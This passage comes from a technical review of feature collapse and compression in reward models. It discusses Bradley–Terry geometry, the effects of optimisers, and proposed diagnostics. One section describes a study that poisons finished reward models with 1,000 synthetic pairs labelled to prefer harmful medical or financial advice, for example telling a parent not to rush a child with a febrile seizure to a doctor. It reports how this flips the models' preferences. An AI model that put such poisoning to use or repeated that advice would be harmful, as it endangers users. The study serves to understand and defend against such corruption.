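This is a full two-point collapse, which is stronger than one might expect from the Bradley–Terry loss, since that loss lets each prompt have its own offset and so allows pairs from different prompts to have different centres. The penalty on feature length removes this freedom because, for a given difference between two vectors, the sum of their squared lengths is smallest when they are equal and opposite. Every pair is therefore centred on the origin. In the example with $a=b=0.01$, every chosen response scores 2.47 and every rejected one scores −2.47, whatever the prompt.

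Without the penalties, the gradients on the two features of a pair are equal and opposite, so each step moves the features the same distance in opposite directions and their midpoint stays fixed. If the midpoints for a poem and a tax question start far apart, they stay exactly that far apart however long training continues. The difference within each pair does lengthen and turn towards the head, but its length grows only about as fast as the square root of $\log t$, so it would take a very long time to dwarf the distances between prompts. Gradient descent on free features without regularisation therefore makes the pair differences agree, but does not bring the features together at two shared points.

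Some models of classifiers produce collapse without regularisation. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) derives it from the training dynamics of small networks on well-separated data. In these networks, the directions of the features converge, but their lengths converge only if the network normalises them.

Most language models normalise their last-layer features. If every feature vector has the fixed length $\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the number of dimensions, the pair calculation needs a penalty only on the head. For any head $w$, the margin is largest when the chosen feature points in the same direction as $w$ and the rejected one in the opposite direction, so two-point collapse is again optimal. With 1,024 dimensions and a head penalty of strength 0.01, the margin settles near 10.6. Real normalisation layers usually multiply each dimension by a learned factor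 afterwards, which lets the lengths vary somewhat.

### Ranked lists

Two points can't represent a ranking of three or more responses, but a similar argument applies. Each feature vector has a part along $w$ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part changes no score and adds to the penalty on length, so it is zero at the optimum, and all the features lie on a single line through the origin. Prompts with the same number of ranked responses also have the same convex problem, so their best responses all share one point on the line, their second-best responses share another, and so on.

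With three responses per prompt, all three pairs in the sum, and $a=b=0.01$, the scores are 4.95, 0 and −4.95. With five responses, they are about 9.7, 4.7, 0, −4.7 and −9.7, which are nearly evenly spaced. Every prompt gets the same scores, as Song and colleagues predicted, but regularisation limits their range, rather than an assumption that scores lie between 0 and 1.

This changes when features are normalised, because a line through the origin contains only two points of any given length, so a middle response can't lie on it. To score 0, its feature vector must be at right angles to $w$, but it may point in any direction within the remaining $p-1$ dimensions without affecting the loss or the penalty. Middle responses to different prompts would have the same score but possibly quite different features. A reward model trained on long rankings might therefore show reward collapse but only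 partial feature collapse.

### Regression and ordered grades

Two proved results come close to these calculations. One concerns regression, in which a network predicts numbers instead of classes. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, trained networks on six datasets, including simulated robots, driving images labelled with the car's speed, and about 25,000 photographs of faces labelled with age. With $n$ target numbers, the last-layer features contracted to the $n$ dimensions spanned by the last-layer weights. With a single target, such as age, the features contracted to a line rather than to points, because a network that predicts age has to keep 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds apart.

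In those experiments, features did not collapse when weight decay was exactly zero, but a small positive amount was enough to make them collapse. Andriopoulos and colleagues derive the same dependence on weight decay from an unconstrained features model with squared error. Their setting would include a reward model trained to predict numerical ratings. A reward model trained on comparisons has no target numbers, so the ranking loss and the penalties determine the spacing along the line.

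Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same contraction in several layers below the last one, again only with weight decay. One of their datasets records four running times for each of 240,000 configurations of a GPU program, and the four times largely rise and fall together. Their collapsed networks learned the smaller number of dimensions along which the targets mainly varied. If this carries over to reward models, replacing a collapsed model's head would not recover information lost in the last layer, and using features from a layer or two earlier might not either.

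The other result concerns ordinal regression, in which the labels are ordered grades, such as one to five stars. The standard model computes one score, $w^\top h$, and uses thresholds to divide the scores into grades. Like a reward model, it has a single weight vector. Ma, Obuchi and Tanaka (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression*, analysed it with unconstrained features, regularisation and fixed thresholds. At the optimum, all examples of a grade share one point, and these points lie along $w$ in the order of the grades. If the regularisation is strong enough, everything shrinks to zero, just as the pair calculation gives zero when $ab$ reaches 1/2.

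The main difference is that thresholds fix absolute positions for the grades, whereas comparisons fix only distances between responses. Some reward models combine the two. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) takes labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" and applies an ordinal model to the difference between two scores. By analogy, the feature differences for each level of preference should converge to a separate point on the line. The paper also trains the thresholds along with the reward model. It reports that gradient descent can make them arbitrarily large without raising the loss, so it adds a regulariser. Similarly, a head trained on separable data grows without limit.

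Weighting the ordinary loss by preference strength also separates the levels, but only slightly. If half the pairs have strength 1 and half have strength 3, the pair calculation with $a=b=0.01$ gives margins of about 5.0 and 6.0. The features still lie on one line, but at four points instead of two.

### Whether fine-tuned transformers meet the assumptions

The most obvious objection to the unconstrained features model is that no real network can move each feature independently. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) partly answer this objection in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They prove that as transformers with normalisation layers and weight decay get deeper, the best solutions of the full training problem approach those of an unconstrained features model with normalised features. The proof covers a wide class of continuous losses, which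 appears to include Bradley–Terry, but they work out the collapsed solution only for cross-entropy and squared error. If Bradley–Terry is included, the calculation above for normalised features would give the solution for pairs.

But their theorem concerns the global optimum, and a fine-tuning run may stop far from it. As stated, the theorem also requires a transformer whose width is more than twice its vocabulary size, while current models have widths of a few thousand and vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. It also doesn't show that gradient descent takes the same path in both problems. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) notes that free features have different training dynamics from those of a real network.

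In the unconstrained features model of a reward model, the gradient on each feature vector has length $\sigma(-m)\|w\|/N$, which depends on the margin $m$ but not on how similar the two responses are. A correct program and a copy with one wrong line would therefore move apart as readily as a refusal and a harmful answer. In a real network, the same weights produce both features, so when the two texts are nearly identical, the changes that would raise one score and lower the other almost cancel.

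Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked this out for the Bradley–Terry loss. For the reward head, the length of the gradient from a pair is exactly

$$\sigma(-m)\,\|h_c-h_r\|,$$

and for the rest of the network they derive an upper bound that is also proportional to the feature distance. They then grouped comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, so that the pairs in each group had nearly the same margin. Within every group, gradients grew with feature distance. Pairs that test reasoning had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients of the four categories in the test.

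Collapse would require all pairs to end up the same distance apart. The pairs that start closest together are pushed apart most weakly, which would delay collapse and might prevent it in a short run. This fits Hong and colleagues' observation that distances between chosen and rejected features became more uneven during an epoch of training. Xie and colleagues propose dividing each pair's loss by its feature distance, scaled by a running average of the distances. They tested this on models of two and three billion parameters, trained on 80,000 comparisons, and report gains of over 5% on the reasoning category. Their correction should also make the separation of pairs more uniform, though they did not set out to study collapse.

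Weight decay gives another reason to doubt this view. Most developers fine-tune language models with AdamW, which shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction at each step, separately from the gradient update. Adam instead adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling it. *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared these and other optimisers in more than 3,900 training runs, mostly of small image classifiers trained for 200 epochs. Networks trained with Adam or plain stochastic gradient descent came close to neural collapse, while those trained with AdamW did not.

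This doesn't mean that AdamW protects a reward model. Much of the evidence that AdamW prevents full collapse in classifiers comes from a measure Zhao and colleagues introduce, the sum of the classifier's weight vectors, which must go to zero in full collapse but grew under AdamW. A reward head is one vector, so it has no such sum. A two-class classifier can be rewritten as a single head equal to the difference between its two weight vectors, and their sum then has no effect on predictions. In the simplified problem for which Zhao and colleagues prove their result, the squared length of the sum tends to $(K-2)^2/\lambda^2$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay, so it tends to zero with two classes. In their best AdamW run, the spread of features within classes fell by more than 99.5% from its initial value, though alignment between the weight vectors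 and the class means lagged behind.

In the same experiments, two runs that differed only in momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, reached almost the same training loss with considerably different geometry, so near-zero loss isn't sufficient evidence of collapse. The researchers also blended Adam with AdamW while keeping the total weight decay constant. More of Adam's kind of decay brought the networks closer to collapse, but accuracy on held-out images hardly changed. This result counts against Papyan and colleagues' suggestion that the benefits of training past zero error come directly from neural collapse.

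Whatever the optimiser, weight decay has little time to act in a typical fine-tuning run. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, AdamW shrinks each weight by one part in a million per step. One pass over 80,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes 1,250 steps, so the total shrinkage is about 0.1%. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained residual networks on small images with weight decay that was about a hundred times stronger per step, for hundreds of epochs.

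Rupa's experiments also show how long collapse can take after the training error reaches zero. In one, a network trained with cross-entropy classified all its training images correctly from epoch 10. After 600 epochs, the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them was still above 0.076, and Rupa counted such a network as collapsed at 0.01. Only runs that switched to squared error after the first 200 epochs collapsed. Bradley–Terry is a form of cross-entropy, so a reward model that fits every comparison by its third epoch might still be far from collapse. The classifiers of Papyan and colleagues did collapse under cross-entropy, so the delay isn't universal.

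Predicting the next token is a kind of classification, so language models provide a partial test of this view. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which researchers normally expect neural collapse: few enough classes for the number of dimensions, equal numbers of examples per class, unambiguous labels, and training past zero error. Ordinary language modelling violates all four. Reward modelling comes closer to meeting the first two, because every comparison supplies one chosen and one rejected response. It falls well short of the third, because labellers often disagree, and seldom meets the fourth. Wu and Papyan also cite evidence that memorising wrong labels makes collapse less complete.

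They trained 230 small language models on simple children's stories for up to ten epochs, varying width, depth and weight decay. Larger models and those trained for longer came closer to collapse in some respects. Their features preceding a given token were closer together, and the average features for different tokens were more evenly spread. But the weight vector for each token did not align with its average feature vector, much as in the AdamW classifiers. If reward models behave similarly, their features could lose variety without lining up along the reward head. The models closer to collapse also predicted held-out text better, even among models that differed only in random seed, so partial collapse wasn't a sign of overtraining in these models.

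### What to measure in a reward model

Since a reward head breaks some of the standard measures, a test would need quantities that fit paired data. Let $d_i = h_{c,i}-h_{r,i}$ for each comparison, let $\bar d$ be the average of these differences, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of all the features. Useful quantities include:

- The spread of pair differences, $\sum_i\|d_i-\bar d\|^2 / \sum_i\|d_i\|^2$. It is 0 if all the differences are identical and 1 if they cancel out on average.
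- The share of feature variance along the head, $w^\top\Sigma w / (\|w\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma)$. If 2,048 dimensions varied equally and independently, it would be about 0.05%. On a line along the head, it is 100%.
- Effective rank. One common version divides the singular values of the centred features by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of the results. Ten equal values give 10, while two values in the ratio 9 to 1 give about 1.4.
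- The spread of pair midpoints, relative to the average squared distance within pairs. This shows whether different prompts still occupy different places.

No single number distinguishes the possible outcomes, but the four together do:

| Outcome | Spread of differences | Variance along head | Effective rank | Spread of midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen point, one rejected point | 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
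| Features on a line along the head | varies | 100% | 1 | varies |
| Identical differences, prompts still apart | 0 | usually well below 100% | usually above 1 | above 0 |

Rangamani and Unal use a measure similar to the variance share. For a model with $n$ targets, it is the fraction of feature variance outside the $n$ leading directions. A reward model has one target, so this is the fraction outside the single leading direction, which may differ from the head's direction $w$. Comparing the two measures shows whether the features have lost variety in general or have specifically aligned with $w$.

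A small collapse measurement at the end of training is weak evidence by itself. Zhao and colleagues note that neural collapse has no agreed cut-off, and they compare each run with the network's initial values and the lowest values in any run. For a reward model, the natural baselines are the language model before preference training and the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy. The measurements should also cover held-out comparisons, because the unconstrained features model applies only to training responses. If features collapsed on the training set but stayed varied on new responses, the collapse might never affect a policy.

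A search found no study that tracks such quantities in a reward model near zero loss. The closest measurements are the feature distances reported by Xie and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues. A direct test could take fairly little compute. It could train a model of about a billion parameters on a few thousand comparisons for tens of epochs, varying the weight decay and the optimiser between runs.

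## The view that preference training compresses features early

The feature collapse derived for pairs requires long training and some weight decay. A third view is that preference training compresses features much earlier, during the first pass over the data, while the ranking loss is still high. If that is right, stopping after one epoch would not prevent the damage.

### A new head on old features

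In the 2024 version of this view, the reward head causes the early compression because its weights start out random. The Bradley–Terry gradient moves the features of a chosen response along the head's weight vector $w$ and those of a rejected response the opposite way. That direction is arbitrary until the head has learned something, but training still adjusts the network below to move features along it. Earlier work on image models had found that a random head can distort pretrained features in this way and lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) aimed to prevent the same distortion in reward models.

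Their Generalizable Reward Model keeps the language model's vocabulary head alongside the new reward head. Both heads read the same features, and training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{LM}}, \qquad L_{\text{LM}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\big),$$

where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the ranking loss and $\pi(y_c\mid x)$ is the probability that the vocabulary head gives to the chosen response. By default $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The language term keeps the features useful for producing text. At the position that the reward head reads, it can only do this indirectly, through the shared weights, because the vector at the last token has no next token to predict.

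Yang and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models on different amounts of data and tested them on comparisons from two other sources, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Head only" means the language model stayed frozen.

| Training pairs | Test set | Head only | Ordinary fine-tuning | With language term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
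| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.6 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 68.2 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 69.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning did worse on HHH-Alignment than training the head alone, as expected if it had distorted the features. The two methods were level on MT-Bench. By 40,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning did better on both benchmarks, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that enough data can offset the harm. But at 400,000 pairs the language term still raised the HHH-Alignment score by more than six points, so it probably does more than prevent distortion.

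One of their side experiments suggests the same. They applied the language term to general text from web pages, books and papers instead of to the chosen responses. If the term worked only by preserving old features, general text should work just as well. With 400,000 pairs it nearly did, but with 40,000 it reached only 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, half the gain. Their default model also has a larger, nonlinear reward head that the ordinary models lacked. The head can't be the whole explanation, because turning off the language term lowered scores on the unfamiliar data.

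The language term also helped in policy training. Yang and colleagues ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty and used a larger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. With ordinary reward models, the gold score soon began to fall while the learned reward kept rising, but both rose when the language term was included.

These results are all accuracies and rewards. Yang and colleagues didn't report angles or distances between features, so feature distortion is their explanation for the results, not something they observed.

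### Two reward models retrained on 1,000 pairs

Puri and Prakash measured compression directly while studying whether a small amount of harmful data can corrupt a reward model. They started with two finished reward models, the eight-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, each already trained on 26 million comparisons.

Each new run lasted one epoch and used 1,000 synthetic comparisons from a single field, medicine or finance. Each comparison paired a sound answer with a plausible but harmful one, and the harmful one was labeled "chosen". One pair was about a two-year-old who had just had her first seizure, during a fever. The sound answer told the parent to take her to a doctor that day, and the harmful one said there was usually no need to rush. A control run used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labeled "chosen".

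The test set had 799 new pairs of sound and harmful answers, covering eight kinds of advice and written by a different language model. For each pair, Puri and Prakash calculated the cosine between the two last-token feature vectors. They then averaged the cosines and converted the result to an angle. In the Llama model, this angle fell from 27.6° before retraining to 3.6° after the medical run, 4.0° after the financial run and 4.0° after the politeness run. In the Qwen model, it fell from 31.3° to 11.8°, 11.7° and 8.0° after the same three runs.

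Surprisingly, the politeness run reduced the separation between sound and harmful answers at least as much, to within half a degree, as the runs that taught the model to prefer harm, even though its training data contained no harmful answers. But it changed the model's preferences far less. The original Llama model never preferred the harmful answer. It did so in 88% of pairs after the medical run and more than 95% after the financial run, but in only 9.5% after the politeness run. The politeness run was an imperfect control because its politer answers were also longer, vaguer and more hedged, which may account for some of that 9.5%.

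Most runs used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning of the Llama model produced the same compression, so LoRA isn't the cause. The compression was weaker when Puri and Prakash averaged the features over all the tokens of each response, with the angle in the Llama model falling only from 28.8° to between 22° and 24°. The network still represented the two answers quite differently across most of their length, but the difference was much smaller in the one vector that determines the score.

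### Compression at a high loss

Compression was well under way by step 10 of 63, after 160 comparisons. Puri and Prakash tracked it by the angle between each kind of answer and the reward head. In the original Llama model, the average sound answer lay at 77.9° to the head and the average harmful answer at 92.8°, a gap of 14.9°. By step 10, that gap had shrunk by about 70%, and the equivalent gap in the Qwen model had shrunk by about 60%.

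The harmful runs had barely begun to fit their labels by then. Ten steps into the medical run, the Llama model still scored the sound answer higher in 92% of test pairs, and its average margin under the new labels was −8.3. The average Bradley–Terry loss on those pairs must therefore have been at least 8.3, or twelve times the loss from giving every response the same score. So this kind of compression doesn't require near-zero loss.

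Features in the Llama model have a reported length of about 145 units and the head about 1 unit, and neither length changed much in training. At these lengths, each degree near a right angle changes the reward by about 2.5 points. The original 14.9° gap therefore gives the sound answer a margin of 37 points, which matches the reported average. After the medical run, the gap was about 1° in the other direction, which favours the harmful answer by 2.6 points.

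The head could move only slightly during training, because AdamW changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. With Puri and Prakash's learning rate of 0.00001, falling to zero over 63 steps, all 4,096 weights together could shift the head by about 2% of its length. Puri and Prakash point out that they trained the head in full, and they take its stability as a sign that training did not require moving it. They also note that this stability may depend on the learning rate and the single epoch.

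The change would mostly not show up on a benchmark that measures only rankings. On RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four responses, the Llama model lost 4.8 and 5.3 points overall in the harmful runs, and the Qwen model lost 3.5 or less. Even after retraining, the Llama model outscored the original Qwen model. Yet the spread of the Llama model's raw scores on the same test shrank by a factor of three to six in every category, and by a factor of up to seven with full fine-tuning.

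### What might cause the compression

Puri and Prakash call the compression procedural, meaning it comes from the fine-tuning procedure and not from harmful content. The control run supports this but doesn't show which part of the procedure causes the compression. Two features of their set-up could be responsible.

One is reward centring, a small extra penalty in their recipe meant to stop scores drifting away from zero. In its common form, it adds the squared sum of a pair's two scores to the loss, multiplied by a coefficient, which here is 0.01. The original Llama model gave the sound test answers an average score of about 30. If the control's training answers, which were all sound, scored about the same, the penalty would begin at 0.01 × 60², or 36 per pair. It would pull each score towards zero with a gradient of 1.2, while the ranking loss can never exert more than 1.

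The final scores fit this explanation. The average score for sound answers fell from 30 to about zero in all three Llama runs, including the control. The ranking loss alone gives little reason for this fall, since it depends only on differences. But centring doesn't require compression. The network could have subtracted 30 from every score, which would have left harmful answers near −37. Instead, they ended the control run near −3, as if training had weakened whatever used to produce high scores.

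Confident mistakes are the other possible cause of the early compression. Suppose a model gives one training pair a margin of 10 and another a margin of −10. The average loss is 5. If both margins shrink to zero, the average loss drops to 0.69, so shrinking margins can lower the loss before the model has learned anything about the new labels. In the harmful runs, the Llama model started out confidently wrong under the new labels, with margins around −36 on medical test pairs. In the control, it preferred the less polite answer in 60% of pairs, so it may have had many smaller errors to undo. With the lengths of the head and features nearly fixed, the only way to shrink a margin is to reduce the angle.

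Two inexpensive runs could test these ideas, one without the centring penalty and one on 1,000 pairs that the original model already ranks correctly. If compression appeared in both, narrow preference training itself would be the likelier cause. So far, almost every configuration has been run only once, both models come from the same developer, and the training and test data are all synthetic advice.

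### The same pairs under DPO

Puri and Prakash also trained the language models that the two reward models were built on, using the harmful pairs. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss has the Bradley–Terry form, but the score is an implicit reward, equal to $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model.

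The features moved apart under DPO. The angle between sound and harmful answers grew from 19.0° to between 51° and 56° in the Llama model, and from 18.9° to about 26° in the Qwen model. The Llama model also came to give the harmful answer a higher probability per token than the sound one in about 70% of pairs, up from 25%. A model can therefore reverse a preference without any compression. The Qwen model's share rose only from 22.5% to about 30%, so it adds little support for this conclusion.

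DPO differs from reward-model training in several ways, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. The implicit reward sums contributions from every token, so the loss puts no special constraint on the last token's vector. At the first step the model is identical to its starting copy, so every margin is zero and there are no confident mistakes to correct. The DPO loss they describe also has no centring term.

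Supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on the chosen responses and involves no comparisons, reduced the angle in the Llama model from 19.0° to between 8° and 9°. It had almost no effect in the Qwen model. The Llama result shows that some compression at the last token can happen without a ranking loss.

Results for other kinds of training are also mixed. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracked effective rank in Tülu, a language model based on Llama-3.1-8B, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. Effective rank fell steadily only during reinforcement learning. But effective rank measures variety across many texts, and two answers to one prompt can move apart even as it falls.

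### Why close pairs stay close

Compression would matter less if further training quickly separated important pairs again, but the gradient analysis by Xie and colleagues suggests that it may not. In their analysis, the length of the gradient at the reward head is the prediction error, $\sigma(-m)$ for a margin $m$, times the feature distance. Two pairs with a margin of zero each have an error of 0.5, so if their feature distances are 10 and 0.5, their gradients have lengths 5 and 0.25.

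A close pair that the model ranks wrongly can have a smaller gradient than a distant pair that it ranks correctly. With a margin of −2.2, the close pair has an error of 0.9, and at a distance of 0.5 its gradient is 0.45. A distant pair with an error of 0.1 and a distance of 10 has a gradient of 1. The angles in the retrained Llama model imply that the distance between a sound and a harmful answer falls from about 70 to about 9, so the same error produces roughly an eighth of the gradient at the head.

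For the rest of the network, the relation is only an upper bound, and it assumes that responses with similar features also have similar gradients. Compression could break that assumption, because it can give very different texts nearly the same final feature vector. In the models that Xie and colleagues trained, feature distance was a good approximation of the full sensitivity of a pair's margin to the weights. The correlation between the two was 0.93 in Gemma, and in Llama it rose from 0.68 at the start to 0.93 after some training.

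Their fix, NormBT, multiplies the loss for each pair by

$$\frac{\mu}{\|h_c-h_r\|+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distances and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\mu$ is 5, the two pairs in the first example get weights of 0.5 and 10, and both then have a gradient of 2.5. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss simply by making the distance larger.

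The gains were concentrated where the analysis predicted. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for models trained on 80,000 comparisons from each of two collections.

| Model and training data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Overall, ordinary loss | Overall, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
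| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

Many of the reasoning pairs consist of two programs that differ by a single mistake. In one pair, the correct program checks whether each candidate factor is prime, while the wrong program checks the original number. Over five runs on 40,000 comparisons, NormBT improved reasoning by an average of 5.2 points, with a standard error of about 2, and showed no clear change on safety. It also did better at best-of-$n$ selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of up to 402 responses and a larger reward model judges the choice. Xie and colleagues didn't train a policy.

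Without the running average, the overall score fell to 67.8, well below the score with the ordinary loss, because the typical distance shifts a lot during training. Normalising the features before the head didn't help, because it leaves the relative distances between pairs mostly unchanged.

When two responses are close because they are equally good, NormBT gives extra weight to an arbitrary label. Xie and colleagues argue that such pairs are rare in their filtered data and say that noisier data might need more care. They trained with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, where a smaller gradient directly means a smaller step. AdamW rescales each weight's step, which would largely cancel a uniform eightfold drop in the gradient but not an imbalance between close and distant pairs in the same batch.

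The analysis explains why fine distinctions are slow to learn, but it doesn't show that preference training creates small distances. A correct program and a copy with one wrong line are already close together in the language model before preference training begins.

### Where in the network a preference appears

Compression at the last layer would be easier to repair if the layers below still held a clear preference. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) multiplied the last-token vector at every layer by the final reward head to find where a preference appears in two released reward models. In an earlier Skywork model based on Llama, the score difference between preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate objectives, the difference reached half its final size earlier, at 64–78%, with much more variation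 between pairs.

These depths show when a preference lines up with the reward head. An earlier layer could hold the same information in another direction, which this method would miss. Nadaf also ranked the network's components by importance in two ways. The last few feed-forward blocks dominated the ranking based on what each component adds to the score. When Nadaf instead swapped a component's activity between the preferred and rejected responses, some of the largest effects came from early and middle layers. The two rankings had average correlations of −0.26 and −0.03 in the two models, although each correlation came from a single pair of responses.

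The angles that Puri and Prakash measured are consistent with compression that begins well before the last layer. In their Llama model, the harmful and politeness runs followed almost the same path from layer 13 onwards. Replacing the head would therefore not undo the compression, and it's unclear how many earlier layers would also have to change.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a study from ETH Zürich, examined features at layer 12 to find out why a reward model may reverse its ranking of two responses when someone rewords them without changing their meaning. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal vectors as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained a classifier to recognise the rewordings that had reversed a ranking. In one Skywork model, the classifier was right 51% of the time with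 the raw vectors, about chance, and 95% with the autoencoder features.

That doesn't show that the features cause the reversals. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, so the classifier may partly be detecting its style. The comparison also favours the autoencoder, which processes every token before averaging, whereas the raw vectors are averages from the start. Intervening on the features is a better test. A learned correction based on them restored the right ranking for 81% of pairs in which the researchers had added misleading phrases, such as a false warning, but for only 21% of the reworded pairs. On factual questions, it restored 92% and 52% respectively. This method therefore traces some brittle preferences to identifiable features but misses many that depend on wording.

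That example used the original version of the Skywork model that Puri and Prakash retrained. Its rankings were brittle even though its representations of sound and harmful answers were still 27.6° apart, so brittle rankings aren't a reliable sign of compression.

### Compression compared with neural collapse

The measurements don't support the broad claim that preference training compresses features. On Puri and Prakash's test pairs, the angle between sound and harmful answers was about 19° in both original language models, but 27.6° and 31.3° in the reward models built from them, so training on millions of comparisons seems to have increased the separation. Hong and colleagues found that distances between chosen and rejected features also grew during an epoch of ordinary reward-model training. Compression appeared when someone retrained a finished reward model on a small, narrow set of new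 comparisons. A random head can't explain that compression, because the head in those runs was already trained and hardly changed.

This compression also differs from neural collapse, which leaves the classes far apart. In the pair calculation, a reward model with normalised features places chosen and rejected training responses 180° apart. In the retrained Llama model, chosen and rejected responses from new pairs were 3.6° apart.

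For another purpose, Puri and Prakash report the length of the average feature vector and the average length of the individual vectors, separately for sound and harmful answers. These data allow a closer comparison. When the individual lengths are about equal, the squared ratio of the first number to the second is the average cosine between answers of the same kind. The last two columns below were calculated this way.

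| Model and run | Sound and harmful, same prompt | Two harmful answers, different prompts | Two sound answers, different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 27.6° | 13° | 12° |
| Llama, medical | 3.6° | 3° | 3° |
| Llama, financial | 4.0° | 3° | 3° |
| Llama, politeness | 4.0° | 4° | 3° |
| Qwen, original | 31.3° | 18° | 20° |
| Qwen, medical | 11.8° | 17° | 18° |
| Qwen, financial | 11.7° | 11° | 11° |
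| Qwen, politeness | 8.0° | 10° | 9° |

In the original Llama model, two harmful answers to different prompts were closer together than a harmful and a sound answer to the same prompt. The features were grouped more by quality than by prompt, as they would be in a mild form of neural collapse. Retraining weakened that grouping. In all six runs, the spread among answers of one kind grew relative to the distance between kinds, whereas in neural collapse it shrinks towards zero. In the Qwen model after the medical run, answers of the same kind were further apart than a sound and a harmful answer to the same prompt.

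These responses all come from outside the training set, while the theory of collapse concerns the training set. The politeness run is a particularly indirect test, because its training did not require the model to keep sound and harmful answers apart. The medical run is more informative, since the new medical pairs closely resembled its training data. The Llama model ranked 99% of them as its new labels required, with an average margin of 5.4. Its training pairs probably had margins at least as large, and therefore a fairly low loss, even though its features for sound and harmful answers were only a few degrees apart.

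With features this long, the loss can be low even when the angle between them is small. A margin of 10, which gives a loss of about 0.00005, requires an angle of about 4° between the two responses' features if their difference points entirely along the reward head's weight vector. A reward model's features could therefore stay compressed even as the loss approaches zero, and the training loss would not show it.

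## Whether reward models reach near-zero loss, and what they memorise

The theories of collapse describe a reward model after very long training, but most developers stop after one or two passes over their comparisons. A sceptic could therefore argue that reward models in use never get near the terminal phase. On this view, a developer who trained for longer would first run into the more ordinary problem of memorisation, where the model learns the labels of individual training pairs without getting better at ranking new ones. Stopping early would avoid memorisation, and it would also avoid the reward collapse that Song and colleagues describe, because their theorem applies only at the optimum.

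### When the loss can reach zero

If several people label the same comparison and disagree, no scores can bring the loss to zero. With the three-to-one split described earlier, the best margin is $\ln 3$, and the average loss there is

$$-0.75\log 0.75-0.25\log 0.25=0.562.$$

Beyond that point, a larger margin adds more loss on the minority's labels than it takes off the majority's.

Few datasets have enough repeated labels to measure this floor directly, but agreement rates give a rough estimate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports about 73% agreement on the summary comparisons used to train its reward model. The rate ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. The table converts these rates into floors, assuming that every comparison has many labels. The true floor lies between the two columns.

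| Agreement between two people | Floor if all pairs are equally contentious | Floor if every pair is either obvious or a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 73% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 85% | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The floor limits the training loss only if the conflicting labels are in the training set. Most comparisons have a single label, so a large enough network can fit all of them, including the wrong ones, and the disagreement shows up in new labels instead. If a model gives every training label a margin of 5, its training loss is 0.007. If other people relabel the same pairs and agree with the first labels 73% of the time, the model's loss on the new labels is about 1.36, nearly twice the loss from scoring every response the same. Its accuracy on the new labels is still 73%, so overtraining can greatly increase held-out loss while barely reducing held-out accuracy.

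### Cycles

Labels can also conflict across comparisons. If the labels rank A above B, B above C and C above A, the three margins must sum to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so no scalar score can bring its average over the three pairs below 0.693, the value when all three margins are zero. Pooling comparisons from several labellers can produce such a cycle even if each labeller ranks the responses consistently.

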